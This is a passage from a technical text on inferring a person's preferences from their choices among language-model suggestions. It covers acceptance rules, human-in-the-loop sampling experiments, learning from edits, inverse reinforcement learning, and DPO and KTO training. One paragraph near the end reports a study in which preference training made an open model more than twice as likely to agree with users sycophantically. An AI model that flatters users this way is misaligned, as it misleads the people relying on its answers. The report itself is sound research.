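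The exponential and logistic rules nearly agree when acceptance is rare. If the writer had accepted 1%, 2% and 8% of the three kinds, the exponential values would be unchanged and the logistic ones would be 0.70 and 2.15. So the choice between the two rules matters most for the suggestions people like best.

Some observations could distinguish between the rules. Suppose shortening the tool's suggestions makes every kind more desirable by the same amount, and the acceptance rate for description rises from 10% to 11%. The exponential rule then predicts that the rate for plot turns will rise from 80% to 88%, and the logistic rule predicts 82%. The competition rule predicts that the acceptance rates for a complete set of options in one situation add up to one, because under this rule they are the writer's own choice probabilities. The writer's rates add up to 1.1. With 500 suggestions, the standard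 error of that sum is about 0.07, so the excess could easily be chance, but a much longer record with the same rates would rule out the competition rule in this strict form.

The competition rule also needs options defined at a sensible level of detail. The exact wording of a suggested sentence might have a base probability of one in ten billion. If the writer accepts it half the time, the rule gives it an advantage of 23 over everything else. But thousands of similar sentences would probably have served the writer just as well, so the rule should score the kind of sentence rather than its exact wording.

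### What the tool shows and what the writer would write

In the example, the tool's suggestions followed the same probabilities as the base model, but a tool's designers can choose a different proposal distribution. The accept rate can therefore change even when users' desires don't, as may have happened when Cursor's new model raised it.

Suppose a redesigned tool shows the three kinds of suggestion equally often, and the writer still accepts 10% of description, 20% of dialogue and 80% of plot turns. The accepted suggestions are now 9% description, 18% dialogue and 73% plot turns. Under the exponential rule, dividing these shares by the base probabilities would put a plot turn 3.87 above description. Of this, 1.79 (the logarithm of six) arises only because the tool now shows plot turns as often as description. Dividing by the proposal probabilities instead gives 2.08 again, as does using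 the acceptance rates, in which the proposal distribution cancels.

On the competition rule, each suggestion competes with what the writer would have written unaided, which doesn't depend on what the tool shows. If the writer responds to each reject by writing something else, in proportion to P, the finished text follows P whatever the tool shows. A continuation y ends up in the text either because the tool showed it and the writer accepted it, with probability s(y) P(y), or because the tool showed something else and the writer replaced it with y, with probability (1 − s(y)) P(y). These add up to P(y), so the tool saves typing but doesn't change the story. On the exponential rule, a tool that shows more plot turns gets more of them into the story. Comparing finished texts before and after a redesign would therefore help show which rule the writer follows.

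Under the competition rule, a log that keeps only the accepted suggestions is misleading even if the tool follows the base model. Accepted suggestions appear in proportion to q(x) P(x), which counts the base probability twice, so common continuations look more desirable than they are.

The same calculation applies when a machine does the accepting. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) improves a language model's answer by repeatedly proposing a new version and accepting or rejecting it. When the proposals come from the base model, its probabilities cancel and acceptance depends only on the difference in reward. When they come from a different model, acceptance also depends on both models' probabilities.

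### Why a reject says less

A reject shows that the writer preferred something else, but the log doesn't record what. Rejecting a piece of description, for example, doesn't show whether the writer likes dialogue more than plot turns. Choosing a plot turn over a visible piece of dialogue would be direct evidence about that preference.

Rejects are also weak evidence when they are common. Suppose it is unclear whether the writer accepts 10% of descriptions or 20%. One accept makes the higher rate twice as likely as before, relative to the lower one. One reject favours the lower rate by only 0.9 to 0.8, and it takes about six rejects to offset a single accept. (This assumes that the writer read the suggestion, which a log can't confirm.)

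*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes this difficulty for many kinds of human feedback, which it treats as soft-rational choices from a set of options. The set may be explicit, like two answers on a screen, or implicit. When it is implicit, the analyst doesn't have to list everything the person could have done, but may assume the wrong set and infer the wrong preferences. If the writer rejects a suggested murder because they have a better one in mind, an analyst who assumes the alternatives were description and dialogue may wrongly infer that the writer is avoiding plot turns.

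One remedy is to build comparisons out of single judgements. O'Connor (2025), in the course slides *Instructions and Alignment (II)*, mentions converting yes-or-no ratings of individual items into pairs. This works exactly under the logistic rule. Suppose the writer independently judges one description and one plot turn from the same situation, and accepts only one. The chance that they accepted the plot turn and rejected the description is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The odds are 36 to one, and their natural log is 3.58, the same figure the logistic rule gave before. The threshold cancels only if both judgements share it, so pairing an accept from a hurried morning with a reject from a patient evening would bring the problem back.

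### People as part of a sampler

Psychologists have built experiments in which rejecting one option always means choosing a specific other one. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths (2007) had people perform the accept-or-reject step of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling algorithms. These algorithms start from an object, propose a variation on it, and either accept the variation and move to it or reject it and stay put. With a suitable acceptance rule, the chain ends up visiting each object in proportion to its probability under a target distribution.

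One suitable rule, the Barker rule, accepts a proposal x* over the current object x with probability π(x*)/(π(x*) + π(x)), where π is the target distribution. It works because a chain that is visiting objects with the probabilities in π moves between any two of them equally often in each direction. Suppose a chain is visiting the writer's three kinds of continuation with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The rate of moves from description to plot turns is proportional to 0.3 × 0.4/0.7, and the rate of moves back is proportional to 0.4 × 0.3/0.7. These rates are equal, so the probabilities don't change. This holds if the computer is as likely to propose x* from x as x from x*. Otherwise, the acceptance rule needs a correction, which Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010) give in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*.

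The Barker rule is also the Luce choice rule, a standard model of human choice, and has the same form as Bradley–Terry. Sanborn and colleagues note that it fits people's choices between two options well but doesn't seem to carry over to larger sets, which is a reason for concern about applying the reweighting formula to many options.

In the main experiment, Sanborn and Griffiths taught people to tell two kinds of cartoon fish apart by height. Ocean fish could be any height within a range, and farm fish had heights drawn from a bell curve. The curve's mean was 3.66 or 4.72 cm and its standard deviation was 1.3 or 3.1 mm, depending on the group. Participants then saw pairs of fish and picked the one from the farm, though neither fish was drawn from the farm's distribution. One was the current state of a chain and the other was a proposed change to it, and whichever the participant picked became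 the next state.

Sanborn and Griffiths recruited 50 people and analysed 40. They dropped eight people because their chains started from different heights and never crossed, which suggested the chains hadn't settled. The remaining chains recovered the average heights well. People who had learned wider bell curves also produced wider spreads, although the spreads tended to be larger than those in training.

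The extra spread may come from how precisely people choose. If they choose according to π raised to a power γ, the chain settles on that power of π, not π itself. A power below one flattens a bell curve, doubling its standard deviation at γ = 1/4. The peak and the order of the options don't change, but the chain can't reveal γ. This is the same ambiguity as between b and u. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026), which adapts the procedure to AI models that process images as well as text, states the required assumption as probability matching, where people choose options in proportion to their underlying preference.

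The question put to the story writer also affects what the chain recovers. If they chose between continuations purely by desirability, they would favor a plot turn over description by eight to one, and the chain would settle at 9% description, 18% dialogue and 73% plot turns. If they chose the continuation they were more likely to write, they would favor the plot turn by only four to three, and the chain would settle at the shares in which they actually write each type. The analysis doesn't need the base model in the first case, but in the second it has to divide the base model out to recover the writer's preferences.

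Intara and Gureckis (2025), in *Estimating Intuitive Physical Parameters Using Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, used the method to study people's sense of gravity. Participants watched two animations of bouncing balls and picked the more natural one. In the first experiment, with 30 people in the analysis, the animations differed only in the direction of gravity, and the median of the chains was 0.14 degrees from vertical. In the second, with 35 people, the animations differed in the strength of gravity. The median was 14.5 m/s², compared with a true value of about 9.8, and the values varied widely. Participants might have thought that gravity was stronger than it is, or that the ball was smaller than intended.

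In a third experiment, people therefore also reported the ball's size, and the analysis of 29 people adjusted for their answers. People still tended to choose gravity that was too strong, although they correctly preferred faster motion on screen when the scene was a desktop instead of a gym. So a choice can reflect a belief about the scene as much as the quantity under study, even with a visible alternative and a well-behaved chain.

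The method needs many choices. In *How Red Is a Ladybeetle?*, León-Villagrá, Mathiaparanam and colleagues had each participant make 600 choices between drawings of ladybeetles that varied in size, shape, colour and spots. The 40 people in the analysis accepted about 15% of proposals and converged on red beetles of ordinary proportions. Because successive states of a chain resemble each other, the 600 choices were equivalent to only about 13 independent samples on average.

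These experiments assume the acceptance rule. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023) tested one in *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*. Ten pairs of people, in separate rooms, named colour patches. One partner proposed a name, and the other accepted it or kept their own. For each decision, the researchers calculated the acceptance probability r under the Metropolis-Hastings rule, a close relative of the Barker rule. The Metropolis-Hastings rule always accepts a better proposal and accepts a worse one with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. It predicted people's decisions better than four alternatives, including a constant acceptance rate. But the best-fitting line for the actual acceptance rate was 0.51 r + 0.48, so people accepted about half of the proposals that the rule would almost always reject.

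The partners were told to cooperate, which may have made them more agreeable than a writer alone with a tool. Still, a tendency like this would greatly distort the inferred preferences. If the same line were applied to the story writer's rates of 10%, 20% and 80%, they would become 53%, 58% and 89%, and the exponential rule would put a plot turn only 0.51 above description instead of 2.08.

### What an edit adds

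When the writer edits a suggestion instead of discarding it, the log records the text they preferred. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, treat an edit as evidence that the new text is better than the draft, but not that it is the best possible, because people fix what bothers them and stop. Unlike choosing between two machine-written drafts, editing also lets the user lead the system towards texts it might never have proposed. In tests on three standard tasks, a model learned faster from improved versions of its drafts than from comparisons between pairs of its own outputs, even when the improvements were small or noisy.

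Edits can also yield desirabilities directly, under an assumption much like the balance condition for Markov chains. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) assume that the rate at which a user turns draft y into y′, divided by the rate at which they turn y′ into y, equals the probability of y′ divided by that of y under the user's ideal distribution. That ideal has the same form as the reweighted distribution. The story writer would turn a description into a plot turn at 4/3 the rate of the reverse edit. Because the tool also shows six descriptions for every plot turn, the log would contain eight edits from description to plot turn for each one in the other direction, and the natural log of 8 is again 2.08. In general, the base probabilities cancel and the pairs of draft and edited text follow the Bradley–Terry model.

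The assumption allows a writer to strongly prefer small changes to large ones, as long as a change takes as much effort to make as to reverse, so that the preference cancels out. But cutting a murder from a scene is probably easier than adding one, and we would then infer from the log that the writer wants murders less than they do.

Misra and colleagues compared two ways of learning from edits, using language models to simulate users. When the simulated users fixed everything they disliked in a summary, training on the edited text as a model answer reduced later editing from 0.95 of the draft's length to 0.54. When they fixed only some of it, the same training left the figure at 0.93, whereas treating each edit as a preference over the draft reduced it to 0.83. But with the thorough users, the preference method raised the figure to 1.08. Combining the two methods in training did far better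 on summaries than either alone, with figures of 0.21 for the thorough users and 0.36 for the others. These results do not show that human edits satisfy the balance assumption.

An unedited draft is still hard to interpret. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) use a language model to describe what the user seems to want, based on each edit. If the user changes little or nothing, the system keeps the description it used for that draft, because a model prompted to explain an empty edit would wrongly infer that the user has no preference. When they asked GPT-4, their simulated user, to edit drafts directly, it always changed something, even in drafts that already met the preference they had given it. So they first asked it whether the draft was satisfactory, and requested an edit only if it wasn't.

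## Fitting the desirability terms to a record of choices

With only three kinds of continuation, ratios of counts are enough to give the story writer's desirabilities. Most records don't allow this, because a writer almost never faces exactly the same options twice. The usual solution is to describe each option by its features and estimate how much each feature matters. A feature is any number that one can compute from the option, such as its length, or a 1 if somebody dies in it and a 0 otherwise. Desirability becomes a weighted sum of features,

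u(x) = w·f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

and fitting the model means finding the weights w. (The precision b stays at 1.) A murder that the writer accepts in one scene is now evidence about murders in every scene. In exchange, two options with the same features get the same desirability, even if the writer would never confuse them.

### The likelihood and its slope

The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability that the model, with those weights, gives to the choices the writer actually made. If the writer chose xᵢ in situation i, the log-likelihood is

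ℓ(w) = Σᵢ [ ln qᵢ(xᵢ) + w·f(xᵢ) − ln Zᵢ(w) ]

where Zᵢ(w) is the sum of qᵢ(y) exp(w·f(y)) over the options y in that situation. The best-fitting weights make ℓ as large as possible. The term ln qᵢ(xᵢ) is the offset from the random-utility model. It doesn't depend on w, so one can leave it out when searching for the weights, but the base model still affects the answer through Z.

To see which way to move a weight, we differentiate. The term w·f(xᵢ) contributes the feature of the chosen option, f(xᵢ). The derivative of ln Z is the sum of q(y) exp(w·f(y)) f(y) divided by Z, which is the average of the feature under the model's own predictions. The slope is therefore

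Σᵢ [ f(xᵢ) − Σ_y Pᵢ(y) f(y) ]

or the observed features minus the expected ones. At the best weights the two are equal. If the writer's continuations included 40 plot turns, and plot turns are one of the features, the fitted model has to predict 40.

Differentiating again gives minus the variance of the feature under the model's predictions, summed over situations (with several features, minus their covariance matrix). A variance is never negative, so ℓ is concave. Every local maximum is therefore a global maximum, and any method that keeps climbing will reach the top. The top can still be a flat ridge. If every option in every situation is in English, for example, the choices can't show how much the writer likes English. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove for a broad class of such models that two sets of weights predict the same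 behaviour if and only if they differ along a flat direction like this.

We can justify the same fit without assuming that the person is maximising anything. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the distributions whose average features match the observed ones within a tolerance, and choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from a baseline. The solution is the baseline times exp(w·f), rescaled. So the fitted model stays as close to the base model as the observed averages allow, whatever the reason for the person's behaviour.

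### One weight, worked through

Suppose there is a single feature, equal to 1 for a plot turn and 0 for description or dialogue. The writer's hundred continuations include 40 plot turns, so the weight has to solve

0.1eʷ / (0.9 + 0.1eʷ) = 0.4

which gives eʷ = 6 and w = ln 6 = 1.79. The earlier figure of 2.08 compared plot turns with description only, whereas this one compares them with description and dialogue together, because the feature doesn't distinguish between those two. The fitted model keeps them at their base ratio of two to one and predicts shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, when the real shares were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. It captures 0.31 of the 0.35 nats by which the writer departs from the base model. A second feature for dialogue would recover the other 0.04 and return the familiar 0.69 and 2.08. It would also raise the log-likelihood by 3.5, an improvement that would happen by chance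 less than one time in a hundred if the writer had no preference between description and dialogue. With a hundred choices, the second feature is worth having.

Most fits have no such neat solution, so a computer has to search for the best value in steps. Newton's method sets the size of each step by dividing the slope by the curvature. At w = 0 the expected number of plot turns is 10, so the slope is 40 − 10 = 30. The curvature is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9, and the first step goes to w = 3.33. This is too far, since the expected number is now 76. The next three steps lead to 1.39, 1.82 and 1.79.

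The curvature at the peak also measures the estimate's precision. A sharp peak means slightly different weights would fit much worse. Here the curvature is 100 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 24, so the standard error is 1/√24, or about 0.20. With only ten choices in the same shares, the standard error would be 1/√2.4, or about 0.65.

| Choices | Standard error of w | 95% range for w | 95% range for the change in odds |
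|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.53 to 3.06 | 1.7 to 21 times |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.39 to 2.19 | 4.0 to 9.0 times |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 1.67 to 1.92 | 5.3 to 6.8 times |

From ten choices, we can infer that the writer probably likes plot turns, but we can infer little else. Halving the standard error takes four times as many choices. Estimating a preference for a rare feature takes far more. If the writer used plot turns 1% of the time instead of 40%, reaching a standard error of 0.20 would take about 2,400 choices.

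Each additional feature also adds error. In the classical large-sample approximation, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour set out for these models, a fit with d features and n choices is about d/(2n) nats per choice further from the truth than the best possible weights. With 20 features and 100 choices, this is 0.1 nats, over a quarter of the 0.35 nats that the writer's preferences amount to. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, when the model is correct and actions have deterministic outcomes, no estimator's squared error can shrink faster than in proportion to d/n. The only general ways to reduce the error are to collect more data, use fewer features, or know something about the weights beforehand.

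These figures hold only if the choices are independent. A hundred continuations from one evening's work on one story probably aren't, in which case the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, derive error bounds for records in which each observation depends on the previous one. A simpler precaution is to resample whole stories instead of single choices when estimating the error.

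### Accepts and rejects

A log of accepts and rejects needs a different likelihood, because each entry contains one suggestion and a yes or no. Under the logistic acceptance rule, the log-odds of acceptance are w·f(x) − t, where t is the writer's threshold. This is ordinary logistic regression, which any statistics package can fit, with −t as the intercept. If aᵢ is 1 for an accept and 0 for a reject, the slope is

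Σᵢ [ aᵢ − A(xᵢ) ] f(xᵢ)

where A(xᵢ) is the predicted chance of acceptance. This is again the observed features minus the expected ones, and the problem is again concave.

In the log of 500 suggestions, the writer accepted 40 of 50 plot turns and 60 of the 450 other suggestions. The fitted weight for plot turns is the log odds of accepting a plot turn minus the log odds of accepting any other suggestion, ln(40/10) − ln(60/390) = 3.26. Its standard error is the square root of 1/40 + 1/10 + 1/60 + 1/390, or 0.38. More than two thirds of that sum comes from the ten rejected plot turns, so the tool would have to show more plot turns to reduce the error much, and logging another thousand rejected descriptions would hardly change it.

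The other acceptance rules change the regression. The exponential rule uses the logarithm of the acceptance rate instead of its log-odds, and gives ln(0.8/0.133) = 1.79, the same as the fit to the final shares. For the competition rule, adding an offset of ln(q/(1 − q)) to the logistic regression makes w·f(x) measure a suggestion's advantage over all the alternatives combined.

### When the person always picks the same option

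If the writer chose a plot turn ten times out of ten, the slope of the log-likelihood would be 10(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of a plot turn. This is positive for every w, so no finite w maximizes the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood is −8.0 at w = 2, −0.59 at w = 5 and −0.004 at w = 10, and it keeps approaching zero as w grows. Software will stop at some large w that depends on its settings. If the writer never chose a plot turn, the estimate would go to minus infinity in the same way. With many features, the problem is common even in varied records, because some combination of features often happens to separate everything the writer chose from everything they didn't.

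Adding the logarithm of a prior to the log-likelihood prevents this. The prior is a probability distribution over the weights that expresses what one believed before seeing the choices. A normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1 implies that a feature most likely multiplies an option's odds by between 1/7 and 7. It subtracts w²/2 from ℓ and w from the slope. For ten plot turns out of ten, the best weight then solves 10(1 − P) = w, which gives 3.03. For a hundred out of a hundred it is 5.12. On less extreme records, the prior changes the weight less when there are more choices. Forty plot turns in a hundred and four in ten both give 1.79 without the prior, but 1.72 and 1.24 with it.

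When the writer always picks the same option, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 2, ten out of ten would give an estimate of 4.31. The choices alone rule out weights below about 3.25 at the 95% level, so the narrower prior overrides them. Reporting a lower limit is then more honest than reporting a single estimate.

Centring the prior on zero means assuming that the person follows the base model unless there is evidence otherwise. If the tool has many users, their average weights would often be a better centre. The tolerance that Boularias and colleagues allow has a similar effect to a prior, because it subtracts an amount proportional to the absolute size of each weight from the log-likelihood. With a tolerance of 0.1 on the share of plot turns, the fitted share for the story writer is 0.3 instead of 0.4, and w falls from 1.79 to 1.35. If the writer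 always picked plot turns, the fitted share would be 0.9 and w would be 4.39. A weight stays at exactly zero if the observed and base rates differ by less than the tolerance, which keeps the list of fitted preferences short.

### Testing the coefficient on log q(x)

The model fixes the coefficient on ln q(x) at one. To test this, we can estimate it instead:

P(x) ∝ q(x)ᵃ exp(w·f(x))

At a = 1 this is the reweighting model, and at a = 0 it is plain softmax. Since ln q(x) is another feature, the log-likelihood is still concave and the same software can fit the model.

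With the single plot-turn feature, the story writer's hundred choices give a = 0. Description is twice as probable as dialogue in the base model, but the writer used them equally often, so 2ᵃ must equal one. The standard error is 0.37, so a = 1 is 2.7 standard errors from the estimate. But this doesn't show that the writer ignores the base model, because a writer who follows the reweighting formula and likes dialogue 0.69 more than description would produce the same record. The test is valid only if the features capture everything the writer cares about, and here they leave out dialogue.

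Choices from several situations make the test more informative. In the earlier example, the base odds of a plot turn against description were 15 times higher at the end of a chapter than in the middle. The writer's odds should rise 15-fold if a = 1 and stay the same if a = 0. If they triple, then 15ᵃ = 3 and a ≈ 0.41. A fixed liking for plot turns or description can't explain this smaller rise, because it would multiply the odds in both situations by the same factor.

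A coefficient like 0.41 means that something is wrong with the model, but there are several possible causes. The base model may be overconfident. If its log-probabilities are twice as far apart as they should be, a person who follows the formula exactly will have a = 0.5. The writer may also dislike predictable text, which would lower the coefficient because a preference for or against typical text is itself a multiple of ln q(x). Or the writer may want fewer plot turns at the end of a chapter than in the middle. Comparing the base model's probabilities with what other writers do in the same situations would help identify overconfidence. The third possibility requires an extra feature that marks plot turns at the end of a chapter.

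### When nobody can list the options

One can't calculate Z exactly, because even a twenty-word sentence has far too many possible wordings to sum over. But Z is the average of exp(w·f(y)) over texts y drawn from the base model, so one can estimate it by sampling as many texts as needed from a language model. Importance sampling then estimates the expected features in the slope by averaging the features of these samples, weighting each sample by exp(w·f(y)).

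Suppose twenty samples for the story writer consist of 12 pieces of description, 6 of dialogue and 2 plot turns. At w = 1.79 each plot turn counts six times, so the weighted share of plot turns is 12/(18 + 12) = 0.4, the correct value. But 12% of the time, a batch of twenty would contain no plot turns. The weighted share would then be zero for any w, and the estimate of w would grow without limit, as it did for the writer who always picked plot turns. Even a batch of 200, reused for all hundred choices, adds an uncertainty of about 0.24 to w, more than the 0.20 from the choices. The problem is worse for preferences about rare things. If a writer loves something that appears in one base-model sample out of ten thousand, measuring how much takes tens of thousands of samples.

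The samples can come from another source, such as suggestions a tool has already shown. Each sample then needs an extra factor of q(y)/s(y), where s is the proposal distribution. Boularias and colleagues developed this method for robots and other agents whose surroundings respond unpredictably. Their samples are whole trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. The unknown probabilities of how the surroundings respond are the same in both distributions, so they cancel from the ratio and there is no need to estimate them.

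They tested it on three tasks. In a simulated car race, ten demonstrations were enough to recover a reward close to the true one, though another method that first learned how the car responds did equally well. On a 50-by-50 grid, that other method failed to learn that the goal was valuable, whereas importance sampling found a reward similar to the true one with ten demonstrations and ten random trajectories. The third task was ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. Using ten recorded human movements, 290 features and 1,000 sampled trajectories, they fitted a reward that led a simulated player to catch the ball every time. Nobody knew the true reward for this task, so the result shows only that the fitted one was good enough for learning to catch the ball.

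Belomestny and colleagues describe another approach, by Uchibe, that uses logistic regression to estimate the log-ratio between an expert's behaviour and default behaviour. For the story writer, one would mix the hundred chosen continuations with a hundred drawn from the base model and train a classifier to tell them apart. The mixture would contain about 40 chosen plot turns and 10 drawn ones, so the classifier's log-odds for a plot turn would be ln 4 = 1.39. The log-odds would be ln(30/60) = −0.69 for description and zero for dialogue. These are the log-ratios ln(P/q) from the first table, obtained without calculating any probability under the base model. However, the classifier will use any difference between the two sets, including typing errors and formatting that the writer has no feelings about.

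### Choices that lead to other choices

In the two-word example, fitting only the first words would give A a preference of 1.05 that reflects the writer's liking for good endings. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) show how to correct this error. They invert Todorov's model of sequential choice, starting from the passive dynamics (the base model) and a record of moves between states.

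Their main algorithm, OptV, has two steps. It first estimates v(x), the total expected cost from each state onwards, by maximum likelihood. This step is the fit described above, with −v in place of desirability. The algorithm then calculates each state's own cost from the formula

cost(x) = v(x) + ln Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′))

where p(x′|x) is the passive probability of going to x′ next. In the two-word example, the first step finds that v is 1.05 lower for A than for B. The sum in the second step is larger after A than after B, by a factor of 3.7/1.3, whose logarithm is also 1.05. The two cancel, and the algorithm correctly concludes that the writer has no preference between A and B themselves.

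Estimating v first is faster than fitting the costs directly. A second algorithm, OptQ, does the latter and must recompute the best behaviour at every step of the search. On a grid-world test, it took about 20 times longer to reach the same result. Fitting the multipliers z = exp(−v) instead of v was also slower, and the search sometimes stopped at a local maximum, since the likelihood isn't concave in z. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier method, is OptQ with equal passive probabilities for all next states, which is the same as setting the coefficient on ln q(x) to zero.

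Economists fit closely related models of sequential choice. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the standard economic model, which adds random shocks to each option's value, predicts exactly the same behaviour as a model in which the person gets a bonus for varied choices. Methods for fitting one model therefore also apply to the other.

Most of Dvijotham and Todorov's tests used the exact frequencies of each move, as if the record were infinite. One test instead used a record of 12,000 moves from a simulated pendulum that had to swing at a steady speed. Even with that many moves, estimating a separate value for every state did poorly. The algorithm recovered the values quite accurately when it used ten smooth features and also adjusted their positions and shapes. However, adjusting the features removes the guarantee of a single peak, so a good starting point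 becomes important.

### The same log-ratio in language-model training

Developers of language models have fitted the same formula on a much larger scale, with a neural network's parameters in place of a few weights, to change a model's behaviour rather than to measure what anyone wants. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjusts the network to make the labellers' choices between them as probable as possible. Each answer's reward is the implied reward described earlier, β times the log-ratio plus a constant. The constant is impossible to calculate for text, but it is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference in rewards. The fit is therefore a logistic regression on differences between log-ratios.

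Each pair pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the other's down, with a weight proportional to the probability that the current model gives to the wrong order. This is "observed minus expected" again. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the model gives both orders equal probability, and almost zero once the model ranks the answers correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. With the weighting, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time in comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning. The largest models they tested had six billion parameters.

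The strength of the KL penalty, β, determines how closely the trained model resembles the labeller. Suppose a labeller prefers plot turns to description by eight to one. With β = 1, training raises the odds of a plot turn eightfold, from 1:6 to 4:3, and the model writes like the story writer. With β = 0.1, one of the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried, the log-ratio has to be ten times larger to represent the same preference. The odds then rise by a factor of 8¹⁰, about a billion, and the model writes almost nothing but plot turns. Multiplying the log-ratio by β still recovers the labeller's preference, but the model's own output greatly exaggerates it.

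*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the log-ratio to single outputs that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, the same kind of data as an autocomplete log. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. For an output with log-ratio r, KTO calculates σ(β(r − z₀)), where σ is the logistic function and z₀ estimates the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model. This is the logistic acceptance rule with z₀ as the threshold, which is why *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) calls KTO a "prospect-theoretic variant of logistic regression".

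KTO maximises the average of these probabilities, whereas logistic regression maximises the average of their logarithms, so KTO nearly ignores examples that fit very badly. If the writer accepted a suggestion whose score is 5 below the threshold, the model gave it only a 0.7% chance of being accepted, and logistic regression pushes its score up about 150 times harder than KTO does. Ignoring such an example is sensible if the writer hit the accept key by mistake, but not if the writer has an unusual taste that the model hasn't learned yet. In tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO scored 53.5% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 42.5% for a version with the logarithm and 40.0% for DPO.

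Those scores measure how well a trained model solves problems. For measuring desirability, KTO's loss is a poor choice. Suppose a writer accepts some kind of suggestion 60% of the time. Logistic regression gives it the score that predicts 60%. Under KTO, with its default equal weights and a fixed threshold, each unit of σ adds 0.6 to the objective from accepts and subtracts 0.4 from rejects, so training pushes the score as high as it will go. At 40% it would push the score as low as possible. The scores therefore show whether each kind's acceptance rate is above or below 50%, but not by how much. For unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the rarer label more weight. In the story writer's log, with 100 accepts and 400 rejects, counting each accept four times moves the dividing rate from 50% to 20%. KTO would then push the score for plot turns up and the score for description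 down without limit, and would not move the score for dialogue in either direction.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also point out that DPO can leave a model more likely to give an answer that most people rejected than the one they preferred. If 60% prefer a plot turn to a description, DPO with β = 1 multiplies the odds of a plot turn over a description by 1.5. Odds of 1:6 become 1:4, so the model still mostly writes description. This may be a fault in a product, but for inference it is what the reweighting model implies, since the log-ratio correctly ranks the plot turn higher and description is common for other reasons.

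DPO and KTO are no longer central to language-model training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change. In 2024, open recipes settled on imitation of good answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. From 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning became the main stage, and in 2026 developers began training many specialist models and merging them into one. According to *PaperGym* (2026), reinforcement learning with checkable rewards is now the dominant method for training models to reason. A checkable reward, such as one for code that passes its tests, doesn't represent any user's tastes. DPO is still used as a middle stage in open recipes, and KTO is still used in research. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, adapts KTO to models that don't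 write from left to right.

Even where DPO is still used, the preferences may not come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines Olmo 3, an open language model whose DPO stage used 125,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, the answer from a large model was marked as preferred and the one from a much smaller model as rejected. After that stage, the seven-billion-parameter version was more than twice as likely to agree with users sycophantically. The log-ratios from such pairs reflect how a large model's answers differ from a small one's, and better fitting cannot make them a record of a person's choices.

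## How well the model predicts people

The story writer is an invented example whose shares were chosen to fit the reweighting formula. Testing the formula on real people requires a measure of desirability that doesn't come from the choices being explained, because desirabilities fitted to those choices can absorb any error. Games are useful for this because most players want to win, and a program can estimate how much each move helps without knowing which move the player made.

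### Players who want to win

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) took models trained to imitate human players and raised the probability of moves that search estimated to be valuable. The imitation model is the base model, and a move's estimated value takes the place of desirability.

The chess experiments used three existing imitation models, each trained on about ten million online games between players of similar rating. The Go experiments used a new one trained on about 73,000 professional games. Before each move, the search explores 50 lines of play, concentrating on moves that are likely under the imitation model or have led to good positions so far. One setting controls the balance between these two criteria. When it is high, the search hardly departs from the imitation model, and lowering it gives the estimated value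 of the moves more influence. The table shows how often the model's top move was the one the person played.

| Players | Imitation alone | 10 (weak tilt) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 (strong tilt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
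| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

A mild tilt predicted people better than imitation alone in every row, and the strongest tilt predicted them worse. The standard errors are about 0.1 points, so the 0.2-point gain for the weakest chess players is marginal, but the 1.1-point gain for the strongest is not. Programs that play well without imitating anyone predict people much less accurately. Three versions of KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, matched 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves. Earlier researchers found a similar gap in chess.

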